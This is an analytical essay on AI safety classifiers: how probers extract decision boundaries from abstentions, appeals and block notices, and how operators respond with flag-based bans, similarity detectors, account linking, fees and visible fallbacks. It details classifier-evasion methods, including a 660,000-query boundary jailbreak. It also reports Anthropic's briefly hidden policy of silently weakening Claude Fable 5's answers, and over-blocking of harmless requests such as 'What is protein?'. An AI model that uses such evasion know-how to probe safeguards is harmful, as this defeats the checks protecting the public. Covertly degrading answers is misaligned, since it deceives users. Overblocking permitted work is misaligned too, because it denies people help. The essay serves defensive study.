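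- **Random abstention:** the filter sends each transaction to review with a probability of 30%, whatever its risk value.
- **Near-boundary abstention:** the filter sends a transaction to review only if its risk value is within a fixed distance δ of the threshold.

If risk values are spread evenly, δ is 0.15 in this example, because a band extending 0.15 on either side of the threshold covers 30% of the scale.

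A fraudster who already knows the threshold may want to get a transaction accepted just below it, where the most profitable fraud is likely to be. Random abstention does little to prevent this, because the first attempt succeeds 70% of the time and at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Near-boundary abstention sends every attempt within the band to review, so the fraudster never gets an automatic acceptance there.

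The advantage can reverse if the fraudster doesn't know the threshold and is trying to find it. Under random abstention, the fraudster learns nothing about the threshold from an "under review" answer, because the filter is equally likely to send any transaction to review. Under near-boundary abstention, if a transaction at 0.5 goes to review, the fraudster can infer that the threshold lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

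With only one feature, this extra information doesn't help the fraudster much. They can run the halving search on the labels alone, repeating a query when the classifier randomly abstains, so ten useful answers take about 14 attempts. Gaikwad reports larger differences for more complicated boundaries.

### How quickly an attacker can learn the boundary

Gaikwad's general result uses two quantities. The first, *d*, measures the classifier's flexibility and is roughly the number of weights for a linear filter. (Formally, it is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of the same family could label in every possible combination.) The second, ε, is the share of ordinary traffic on which the attacker's copy may disagree with the original.

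In the worst case, an attacker facing random abstention needs on the order of *d*/ε queries, while one facing near-boundary abstention needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε). With *d* = 100 and ε = 0.01, these come to 10,000 and about 660. Making the copy ten times as accurate raises the first to 100,000 but the second only to about 1,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures show how fast the number of queries grows but don't predict actual counts.

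The faster rate comes from running the halving search along *d* different directions. A label cuts the remaining range in half, as before. An "under review" answer ends the search in that direction, because it confirms that the boundary is within δ. The speed is limited because describing the boundary takes about *d* log₂(1/ε) bits, and each answer, being one of three possibilities, supplies at most 1.6 bits.

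When abstentions are random, the attacker can learn only from the labels. If the plausible versions of the classifier disagree on only a few rare inputs, most labels are the same under every version, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

Combining the two rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bank uses each rule half the time, still sending 30% of transactions to review. By Gaikwad's formulas, a fraudster who knows the threshold gets an acceptance near it after about three attempts on average. A fraudster who is still learning the boundary needs only about three times as many queries as if the bank always used near-boundary abstention. To slow this learner to the worst-case rate, the bank would have to choose almost all its review cases at random. Gaikwad leaves open whether a rule that changes in response to a user's past queries could stop both kinds of fraudster.

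### The experiments

Gaikwad tested how much near-boundary information helps an attacker on seven classification tasks, including income data, images of digits and clothing, and toxic comments. The target was always a logistic regression model. The experiments on copying used counterfactual explanations instead of abstention, giving the attacker the closest input that would have received the opposite verdict. Each explanation reveals a point on the boundary, so the attacker learns much more from it than from "under review".

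He compared three attackers on the income data. The first submitted random inputs and saw only labels. The second also saw only labels but used ActiveThief, a published method, to choose the inputs its current copy was least certain about. The third submitted random inputs and received both labels and counterfactuals. The table gives the extraction error, the share of new cases on which the copy disagreed with the original.

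| Queries | Random inputs, labels only | ActiveThief, labels only | Random inputs, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.185 | 0.095 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With counterfactuals, 50 queries produced as good a copy of the classifier as 200 random labels did. To reach 2% error, attackers with random labels needed 5 to 200 times as many queries as attackers with counterfactuals, depending on the task. The gap reached 200 times on two of the seven tasks, including toxic comment classification, the closest of the seven to what a safety classifier does.

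The largest gaps come from a comparison with random queries, so they probably overstate the advantage of counterfactuals over a skilled attacker's queries. Gaikwad ran ActiveThief only on the income data, where the error with counterfactuals was between a third and a sixth of ActiveThief's for 200 to 1,000 queries.

Gaikwad also tested attackers who already knew the boundary. They always succeeded within 50 queries when the classifier abstained at random 30% of the time, and never when it abstained near the boundary. But the comparison was uneven, because he made the near-boundary band wide enough to cover 90% of the test inputs, so the successful defence would have sent nine in ten cases to review. The result confirms the logic of the theorem, but doesn't show that the defence is practical.

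### Queues that take only borderline cases

Gaikwad counts a manual review queue as abstention, along with requests for more documents and messages asking the user to try again later, because in each case the attacker sees that there is no verdict yet. His results therefore apply when an operator sends cases near the classifier's boundary to human reviewers, which is a natural way to use their limited time. If users can tell which cases go to review, they can use the queue to test whether an input is close to the boundary.

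An appeals process can leak this information even when every blocked user may appeal. Suppose an operator immediately rejects appeals for inputs with high classifier scores and sends the rest to a person. An attacker who receives "we're looking into it" then knows that the input only just crossed the blocking threshold. The operator can still sort appeals internally if it acknowledges them all in the same way and makes sure response times don't reveal the sorting.

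The attacker learns at the fast rate only when the band is about as narrow as the precision they want. If the band is much wider, they learn from an "under review" answer only that the boundary lies somewhere within it. They could instead try to find the edge of the band and work back from there, but this works only if the edge is exact, and an operator could prevent it by varying the cut-off slightly from case to case. However, a wide band sends many more cases to reviewers.

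A real queue also differs from Gaikwad's model because reviewers eventually decide. Abstaining near the decision boundary stops an informed attacker only as long as no reviewer approves the request. The protection therefore depends on how well reviewers recognise harmful requests, which the theory doesn't cover.

### Where the theory stops

The gap between the two abstention rules is a worst case, and it disappears for some classifiers. When the boundary is linear and the traffic follows a bell curve or a similar distribution, Gaikwad's two rates differ only by constant factors. Lowd and Meek's result is consistent with this, since their attacker learned a linear filter at about the fast rate from labels alone. Gaikwad's proof of the slow rate also assumes that the attacker finds informative inputs about as rarely as they occur in ordinary traffic, so an attacker who knew which inputs to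 try could do much better.

It is also unclear how well the experiments represent current safety classifiers. Gaikwad argues that logistic regression is a reasonable stand-in because operators increasingly put a simple linear classifier on top of a language model, which first converts the text into a list of numbers. But in his text experiments, the attacker had the same language model as the target, so it could work with the same numbers. He doesn't know whether the results would hold for an attacker with a different model. Someone probing a commercial chatbot has to work with words and usually can't see the numbers the system converts them into.

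Copying a classifier is harder than evading it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which either the allowed inputs or the blocked inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Learning the full boundary of such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper gives methods for finding an allowed input close to the attacker's preferred one with only polynomially many queries, without learning most of the boundary. These methods assume that the attacker can submit any combination of features and that the classifier doesn't change.

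An operator therefore can't treat *d*/ε, or any other estimate of the cost of copying, as the number of answers it can safely give.

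## Making repeated probing slow, costly and visible

Attackers don't need an appeals process to collect a classifier's decisions, because every ordinary block reveals one. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers for biological misuse using only whether each query was flagged. This took about 660,000 queries costing $330 for Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 costing $210 for OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans. The researchers recommend that operators monitor batches of interactions as well as single ones, because the attack is hard to stop in any one exchange but sets off many flags.

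Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from all its banned users in the first half of 2026, fewer than the number of answers either attack used. An attacker may learn more from one appeal decision than from one block, but wording appeal decisions carefully achieves little if anyone can buy hundreds of thousands of classifier verdicts for the price of a cheap phone. Operators therefore have to limit ordinary probing first.

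### Why a flagged request costs more than an allowed one

At about a twentieth of a cent per query, money was not much of an obstacle in those attacks. The exemption from bans mattered more. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been measuring the cost of attacks wrongly by counting all queries alike. Uploading an innocent photo to a social network costs almost nothing, while uploading one that the filter flags can lead to a suspension. They write the attacker's cost as

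cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged),

where *Q* is a number of queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*(flagged) is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" tested existing attacks on an image classifier, which flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. The paper then redesigned the attacks to use more harmless queries and fewer flagged ones, which cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new versions needed only two to three and a half times as many harmless queries as before. Others needed hundreds of times as many, which is worthwhile only if being flagged is extremely damaging to the attacker.

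Their most realistic test used a commercial detector of sexual images and 200 sample pictures. The original attack typically needed 225 queries per picture, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned one needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so under a similar rule the original attack would need about 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned one about 12. These are estimates, since the detector had no such rule. An attacker who waited out the one-day restrictions would need fewer accounts.

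The same arithmetic applies to the much larger attack on Anthropic's classifier. If one in ten of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the operator banned each account at its seventh flag, the attack would use up about 9,400 accounts, a serious obstacle for one person with a credit card. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging a defence by how many flags an attacker draws before succeeding. For an operator, flags seem a better target than total queries, because honest users send many queries but usually draw few flags.

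### Rate limits and bans

A limit on total requests mostly just delays an attacker. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service let each user send 1,800 queries a minute, so 660,000 queries would take just over six hours. With a cap of 1,000 a day, one account would need nearly two years, but 660 accounts could still finish in a day. The cap would also restrict the heaviest legitimate customers, such as companies whose software sends thousands of requests an hour.

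A limit on flagged requests targets probing more precisely. If a service wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 a month can expect one block every two months, and the chance of seven in one month is about one in a million. A rule that suspends accounts at the seventh flag in a month would hardly ever suspend such a user.

Under the same rule, a researcher whose subject resembles what the filter is meant to catch would almost certainly be banned. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the researcher's requests, 1,000 requests produce about 20 flags, and the chance of reaching seven is over 99.9%. Real blocks also cluster because people retry, so even ordinary users face a higher risk than a calculation that treats blocks as independent suggests. An operator can soften the rule by counting several attempts at one question as a single flag, or by having a person review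 the flags before they lead to a ban.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all reasons combined, so even a 1% error rate would mean 114,000 accounts were closed wrongly. But a ban costs an organised attacker only about the price of another account.

### Detecting similar requests

Probing tends to produce long runs of nearly identical inputs, and an operator can look for those runs instead of judging each input separately. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes the first such detector for attacks that evade an image classifier. The detector records each user's recent queries and converts every image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. When a new image arrives, the detector calculates its average distance from the 50 closest images in that user's record. If the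 average falls below a threshold, the operator treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections before producing one misleading image. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so they would need that many accounts. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to avoid their own detector. One of these reduced the number of detections to 97 and succeeded in 76% of attempts.

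They also estimated the cost of avoiding detection altogether with one account, assuming the attacker knew exactly which queries would trigger it. If the operator stored each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to send about a million, which would cost roughly $1,500 instead of $20. Storing the queries would cost the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user each month.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, measured on a stream of unrelated pictures in random order. Honest chatbot users, by contrast, ask a question, dislike the answer, change a few words and ask again, so the rate of false alarms on real conversations could be much higher.

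Later work also defeated this detector. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four such systems, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Earlier attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best of these systems, but the paper's attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four. Attackers could learn something from every rejection or ban about which queries the detector counted as similar, so they could probe the detector as well as the classifier.

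*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the same attack beat a newer detector only by distorting the images so heavily that they were no longer useful. Heavy distortion defeats the purpose of an image attack because the attacker wants the change to be invisible. It is less of an obstacle for text, where a strangely worded request can still get a harmful answer.

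Making the detector stricter doesn't solve the problem either, because a looser definition of "similar" catches more people who are merely persistent as well as more attackers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a general class of these detectors can catch, and shows how the limits depend on the false positives an operator accepts.

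### Linking accounts

These measures require the operator to know which requests come from the same person. Feng and colleagues think detectors that monitor one account at a time are easy to beat, because fake accounts are cheap. Some newer detectors compare each query with those from every account, and respond to a match by refusing the query instead of banning the sender. On a popular service, though, this could block innocent users, since thousands of unrelated people may paste in the same homework problem on the same evening.

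Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting its answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation, but the same supply of accounts could also be used to look for gaps in a safety classifier. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which is not unusual for a keen user. One reseller ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

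Banning accounts did not stop operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). After a ban removed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The report also describes a laboratory that probed Claude with over 12,000 requests to test ways of getting it to reveal its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

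Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation, using clues such as network addresses, payment methods and timing, and to act against all of them together. This sets an attacker back much more than a single ban, but mistakes also do more harm, because colleagues, students on a campus network and customers of a legitimate reseller can all look connected. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse.

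*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines whether an operator can still find coordinated accounts from the text of their requests after an attacker removes other clues. Khilar added 50 coordinated accounts to records of real chatbot conversations, giving each the volume of a typical user. His monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction, and compared them with the most closely aligned groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks.

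On 17 weeks of held-out data, the monitor caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that watched each account separately caught essentially none. When the attacker mixed natural prompts into every account, one version of the monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

These results come from conditions that made detection easier, with coordinated accounts making up 14% to 50% of those monitored. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 coordinated accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms down when the share was 2.5% or less. A campaign that grew slowly also escaped detection, because the monitor came to treat it as normal.

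Khilar explains that a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of honest users that week. In his tests, a customer running a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts set off an early version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a real distillation campaign did. An operator that banned accounts on this evidence would also ban honest customers for evaluating its product.

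The method looks more useful as a follow-up to other evidence. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it identified 96% to 100% of the full set. However, he assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size and could set ideal thresholds. An operator that has already caught part of a network through payment records could use the text of requests to find other accounts to review.

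### Random noise

Giving a wrong verdict now and then to confuse attackers would probably not slow them much. If the classifier reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, each answer could still carry about 0.71 bits of information instead of 1, so in principle an attacker would need only about 40% more queries. Simply asking three times and taking the majority verdict would bring the error rate below 1%.

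The harm to honest users would be far greater. A service that wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests would now wrongly block about 5%, 100 times as many, and one in 20 harmful requests would get an answer. The operator could prevent those answers by adding only random blocks, but honest users would still be blocked just as often. Random blocks are also difficult to appeal because nothing in the request explains them.

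Randomising the timing of a penalty makes more sense. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account some time after detection, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. By their estimate, an immediate ban can reveal about 5.6 bits about the similarity detector. Waiting until the user's query count reaches the next power of two lowers this to at most 4.4 bits, but could halve the number of accounts an attacker needs. They also describe shorter delays that allow at most 10% more queries.

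Delaying a ban in this way does little harm to honest users as long as the eventual notice explains it. Where EU law requires a statement of reasons, the operator can postpone the ban but must still give the reasons for it.

### Charging for refusals and sticky routing

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, as of September 2026, the company charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model has produced any output. These charges apply in three categories: biology, development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Refusals at this stage are free in cybersecurity and in the general category for other harms. In every category, a refused request counts towards the customer's rate limit, and if a refusal arrives partway through an answer, the customer pays the usual amount for the text processed so far.

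The company's stated aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them. This is sensible, since innocent people would pay most of the fees in a category with many false positives. But if attackers are rare enough, honest users may still pay most of the fees, just as they can receive most of the flags.

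The fee probably deters small-scale attackers more than large ones. Anthropic's September report describes account networks that pay with stolen cards or use access keys stolen from other companies. The people running these networks don't pay the fee themselves, but a biologist with a small research budget does.

Developers who have turned on automatic fallback also get a feature called sticky routing. After a classifier blocks a request and a weaker model answers it, Anthropic records which model took over and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. For this purpose, the company stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the conversation so far rather than the text. It describes the feature as best-effort, so a request may still go to the original model at any time.

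Anthropic gives cost as the reason for sticky routing, since without it a customer might pay on every turn for an attempt that would predictably be refused. Anthropic makes no claim about probing. The feature presumably slows a prober, because later turns in the conversation no longer produce verdicts from the original model's classifier, but the effect is probably small, since the record covers only one conversation. An honest developer, though, may get weaker answers for an hour because of one false positive, even to questions the classifier would have allowed.

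### A user who rewords a request ten times

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds a malicious script on a server and asks Claude Fable 5 what it did, but the classifier blocks the question. Anthropic lists incident response and analysis of existing malware as benign uses, but it also says it gave this model a larger safety margin than earlier ones, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

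The engineer follows Anthropic's recommendation and edits her message. She removes an alarming word, then adds that the server is offline, then asks about only one part of the script. Her first eight rewordings are flagged, and the ninth and tenth get through. The log now contains 11 similar requests from one account within 20 minutes, nine of them flagged.

A strict operator with a seven-flag rule would have cut off her access after the sixth rewording, before she got an answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of refused requests and calls high similarity among them "a strong indicator" of attempts to break through the safeguards. The detector by Chen and colleagues would not have flagged her, but only because it needs 50 earlier queries to compare against.

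A prober's first 11 requests could look exactly like an honest user's. The differences are in what surrounds the requests, and some are easier to fake than others. The following comparison is inferred from how the two would behave and has not been tested.

| Evidence | Engineer | Prober | How easy it is to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requests over a month | About a dozen, then she stops | Thousands | An attacker can spread them over many accounts but can't do without them |
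| Changes between versions | More context or a narrower question | The same goal in different words | Easy |
| What follows an allowed request | More work on the same incident | The successful wording turns up in unrelated requests | Hard, if the attacker wants to use what they found |
| Account history | Months of ordinary security work | Little else | Possible with a stolen or purchased account |
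| Activity on other accounts | Nothing related | Other versions of the same request | Hard if payment or network records connect the accounts |

It also helps to look at what the account has obtained. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that lists the potentially harmful components each user has received across separate conversations, such as a fake login page or code for sending bulk email. It flags the user when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. Repeating a request adds nothing to the list, so the engineer's nine failures would not count against her. However, a prober who has not yet succeeded would also have an empty list, so the detector can show that rewording has yielded dangerous material but can't identify probing at the start. The paper leaves attackers who use several accounts to future work.

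Since the first few attempts don't distinguish honest users from attackers, the response to them should do little harm if it is mistaken. An operator could allow five blocked versions of a request without penalty, then impose a wait of one second after the sixth, two after the seventh, four after the eighth and so on. An engineer who had nine versions blocked would wait 15 seconds in total. Someone who had 20 blocked would wait about nine hours, which would give a reviewer time to look at the account.

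## Telling people that they were blocked

Every other form of redress depends on people knowing that a safeguard acted, but telling them also gives attackers the feedback that Davies and colleagues relied on in their attack.

### From silence to a visible fallback

The least informative option is silent degradation, in which a service deliberately gives a worse answer and doesn't say so. A shadow ban does much the same to a social media post. A generic notice tells the person only that the service has blocked something. Adding a policy category, such as biology, tells them which area of the rules applied. A visible fallback adds an answer from a weaker model to the notice, and the operator can name the category as well.

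| What the person receives | What an honest user can do | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|
| A silently weakened answer | Nothing, unless they become suspicious | Little from any single answer |
| A generic notice | Reword, complain or go elsewhere | That the classifier flagged the input |
| A notice with a category | Also see whether the classifier mistook the subject | Also which subject the classifier recognised |
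| A visible fallback | Also use the weaker model's answer | The verdict, plus the weaker answer |

The change from silence to a generic notice matters most to both honest users and attackers. It gives honest users their first chance to object, but it also lets attackers learn the classifier's decision on every query. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to avoid giving such notice but gave up within two days.

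### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it said in its launch post that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would always be told when this happened. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the post.

The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which was described on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the technical report published with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage. The safeguard covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips, and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching models. It might alter the prompt, adjust the model's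 internal activity as it ran, or apply a small set of additional trained weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match their models' abilities. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to obey them. A spokesperson later also cited national security, saying the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

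Objections began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from open-model researchers, AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and former employees. Late on Wednesday, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers whose software sends requests to Claude through the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," but kept the restriction.

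Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced a fuller explanation from the company's developer account. Anthropic said that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," which takes time. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, so it could release the model sooner with very few false positives.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained the reasoning for hiding the downgrade from users. If they can see it, they can keep rewording a forbidden request until the downgrade stops, so the classifier also has to catch disguised versions, which many harmless requests resemble. When nobody can tell whether a disguise has worked, the classifier can focus on undisguised requests and leave the harmless ones alone. Mowshowitz accepted this logic but still thought hiding the safeguard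 was the worse choice.

### How much silence slows a prober

An attacker facing a hidden safeguard has to judge from the quality of the answers whether it has acted. Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. Suppose the safeguard reduced Fable 5 to the level of Opus 4.8, and the attacker could see only whether each piece of code passed its tests. If the two models pass with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the attacker accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction, the number of tasks needed is about

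*n* = 2.7 × [√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of software engineering problems, Fable 5 passed 30.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%, so an attacker would need about 70 tasks to tell which model was answering. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 88% without its safeguards and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so the attacker would need about 480 tasks. With a visible notice, the attacker would need only one request to find out whether they had been blocked.

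So hiding the safeguard could make each verdict dozens or hundreds of times as expensive, and the tasks are long. That would defeat an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but it would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded laboratory that only wanted to know whether the safeguard was weakening Claude's answers on a particular project. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, one person expected a Chinese laboratory to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another doubted it, because the laboratory would never have seen the full-strength answers for comparison.

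An honest researcher whom the safeguard affected by mistake would need just as many tasks to confirm that it had, and wouldn't know there was anything to test.

The LessWrong essay also asks why, if silence is so much more secure, Anthropic gave visible notice for biology and cybersecurity, which are more dangerous subjects. One possible reason is that a silently weakened answer can itself be dangerous. If a hospital asks a model to look for security holes and the model deliberately misses some, the hospital may conclude that its systems are safe.

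### What critics said about hiding it

The essay's main objection was that users can't report a false positive they can't see. Earlier Claude safeguards had often blocked harmless requests, and the author credits much of the improvement to users' complaints. Hiding a safeguard removes those complaints and some of the pressure to fix its mistakes. A hidden safeguard could also gradually expand to cover more requests, because outsiders would notice only that the model had got worse at something, without knowing why.

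A visible mistake from the same week shows how useful notice can be. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" produced a downgrade notice. By the time the article appeared, the question was getting a normal answer. It isn't clear that the complaint caused the change, but if the safeguard had been silent, the writer would not have known to complain.

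Critics also feared that the policy would distort research. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI development might have published results for a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. Visible fallback avoids this problem. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and that 20.9% of its attempts switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Readers can therefore see that its score is below 88% because of the switches and not because of a weakness in the model.

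The damage could be worse for a team using Fable 5 to write its experiments. If the model introduced an error into the code for one training method, the team might conclude that the method didn't work. There is no evidence that this happened during the two days the policy lasted. But Anthropic says early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, so the worry was reasonable.

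Mowshowitz thought the greatest harm was suspicion among people the safeguard never affected. He argued that a safeguard that acted on 0.03% of queries but left people worried about 3% of them would be far worse than one that openly downgraded 0.3%. His figures are hypothetical, but the LessWrong author reports that friends working on AI safety couldn't tell whether the policy covered their research and were very reluctant to use the model.

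Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see, because training discourages some kinds of answer. But those limits apply to everyone who uses the model, so published test results still describe the product people get. A safeguard that acts on selected requests can make the product different for each user.

Making the safeguard visible didn't resolve every complaint. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, who felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, praised the quick change but said it hadn't fully restored trust. An appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but people who object to the rule itself need another way to challenge it.

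### Whether visibility caused more mistakes

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers, and a commenter on the LessWrong essay soon reported what looked like one. The commenter had asked Fable 5 to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, but the request was downgraded to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told.

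AI development is one of the three categories in which Anthropic was measuring few false positives by September 2026. This suggests that much of the downside of visibility was temporary and shrank as the company improved the classifier. But the evidence is limited, because a small number may only mean that few people make such requests, and Anthropic has not published a direct comparison of the hidden and visible versions.

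### Categories in Claude's API

When a classifier refuses an API request, Anthropic returns a short explanation and one of the five categories it also uses for billing. If a refusal fits none of them, both fields are empty. The explanation adds little to the category. In Anthropic's example for cybersecurity, the explanation is only that the request "could enable cyber harm".

Even so, the category can help an honest developer. If she asks about a crash in a laboratory's scheduling software and gets a biology refusal, she can guess that the classifier reacted to the laboratory's files rather than to her question. Anthropic's documentation says that harmless work can trigger four of the five categories. For the fifth, reasoning extraction, it lists common causes, such as a template that tells the model to write out its thoughts before answering. Publishing this guidance reveals much less than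 commenting on individual requests, because an attacker can't use it to test a particular wording.

The notice may not reach the person who needs it. The API delivers a refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only for errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to log refusals separately, but people using another company's app see only what that company chooses to show them. Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the weaker model after a block, makes the switch harder to notice because later answers no longer carry the marker for it. The developer has to check the model name and usage record instead.

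### OpenAI's notice of an extra check

OpenAI sometimes notifies users before it has decided whether to block anything. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that some requests in these fields go through an extra automated check, which can delay the answer. If the check finds the answer safe, the user gets it. Otherwise, the product may withhold it. The user doesn't have to do anything in the meantime. The company says the notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a rule violation, which should reassure a nurse or a student seeing it for the first time.

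OpenAI advises users who don't get an answer to check its usage policies and try again with a narrower request that focuses on defence or safety. It warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Users can give a response a thumbs-down where that option exists. They can also contact support if OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work, giving the exact message, the time, the model and a brief description of the task. Without a notice, they would have no message to report.

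A prober might also learn from the notice that a request is close to the decision boundary, but this depends on what triggers the check, which OpenAI doesn't explain. If the check runs on every request about certain subjects, the prober learns little more than the subject. If it runs only when a first classifier is uncertain, the notice works like the near-boundary abstention that Gaikwad studied, and an attacker could use it to find the boundary more quickly. A prober could test this by sending several plainly harmless questions on one subject. If only some of them produced the notice, the subject alone couldn't be the trigger.

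Removing the notice wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the delay could reveal the same thing. Adding checks at random wouldn't fully solve it either. A prober could repeat a request and see whether the check came back, unless the operator made the same choice every time it received the same text. Checking every request on a subject is a better solution, though it requires more computing and makes everyone who works on that subject wait longer.

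### What a fallback gives back

A visible fallback gives people partial redress, because they get an answer immediately without having to persuade anyone. At launch, Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. Mowshowitz argued that users should compare Fable 5 with having only Opus 4.8, since Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unrestricted version. On that view, someone who gets Opus 5% of the time is still much better off than before.

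This argument holds for the average user but not for specialists. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because its classifiers send that work to Opus. A security engineer therefore gains very little from the new model, even if other users' sessions go smoothly.

The loss can also be larger than the difference between the two models suggests. On Terminal-Bench, giving 20.9% of attempts Opus's average score should have lowered the overall score by about 1.1 points, but it fell by 3.7. Chance may explain some of the extra loss. The classifiers may have flagged tasks on which Opus is unusually weak, or changing models partway through a task may have caused problems.

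A fallback doesn't correct the classifier's mistake, and someone who gets a decent answer has less reason to report it. An operator that relies on complaints to find false positives may therefore find fewer after introducing fallbacks.

### The older debate about secrecy and gaming

*The Algorithm Game* (Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing one's behaviour to get a better result without changing the quality the algorithm is meant to measure. By this definition, someone who disguises a request for a toxin is gaming the classifier, but a pharmacologist who adds a true account of her research is not, although both have changed the text. Secrecy is one way for an organisation to respond to gaming, and Bambauer and Zarsky show that rules for or against it have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy.

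Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are more sceptical of secrecy. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), they argue that people can game a system in fewer situations than organisations claim, even when they know how it works. Whether people can game it depends largely on how easily they can change the features the system uses and how closely those features track what it is meant to measure. They also warn that organisations have their own reasons to keep too much secret.

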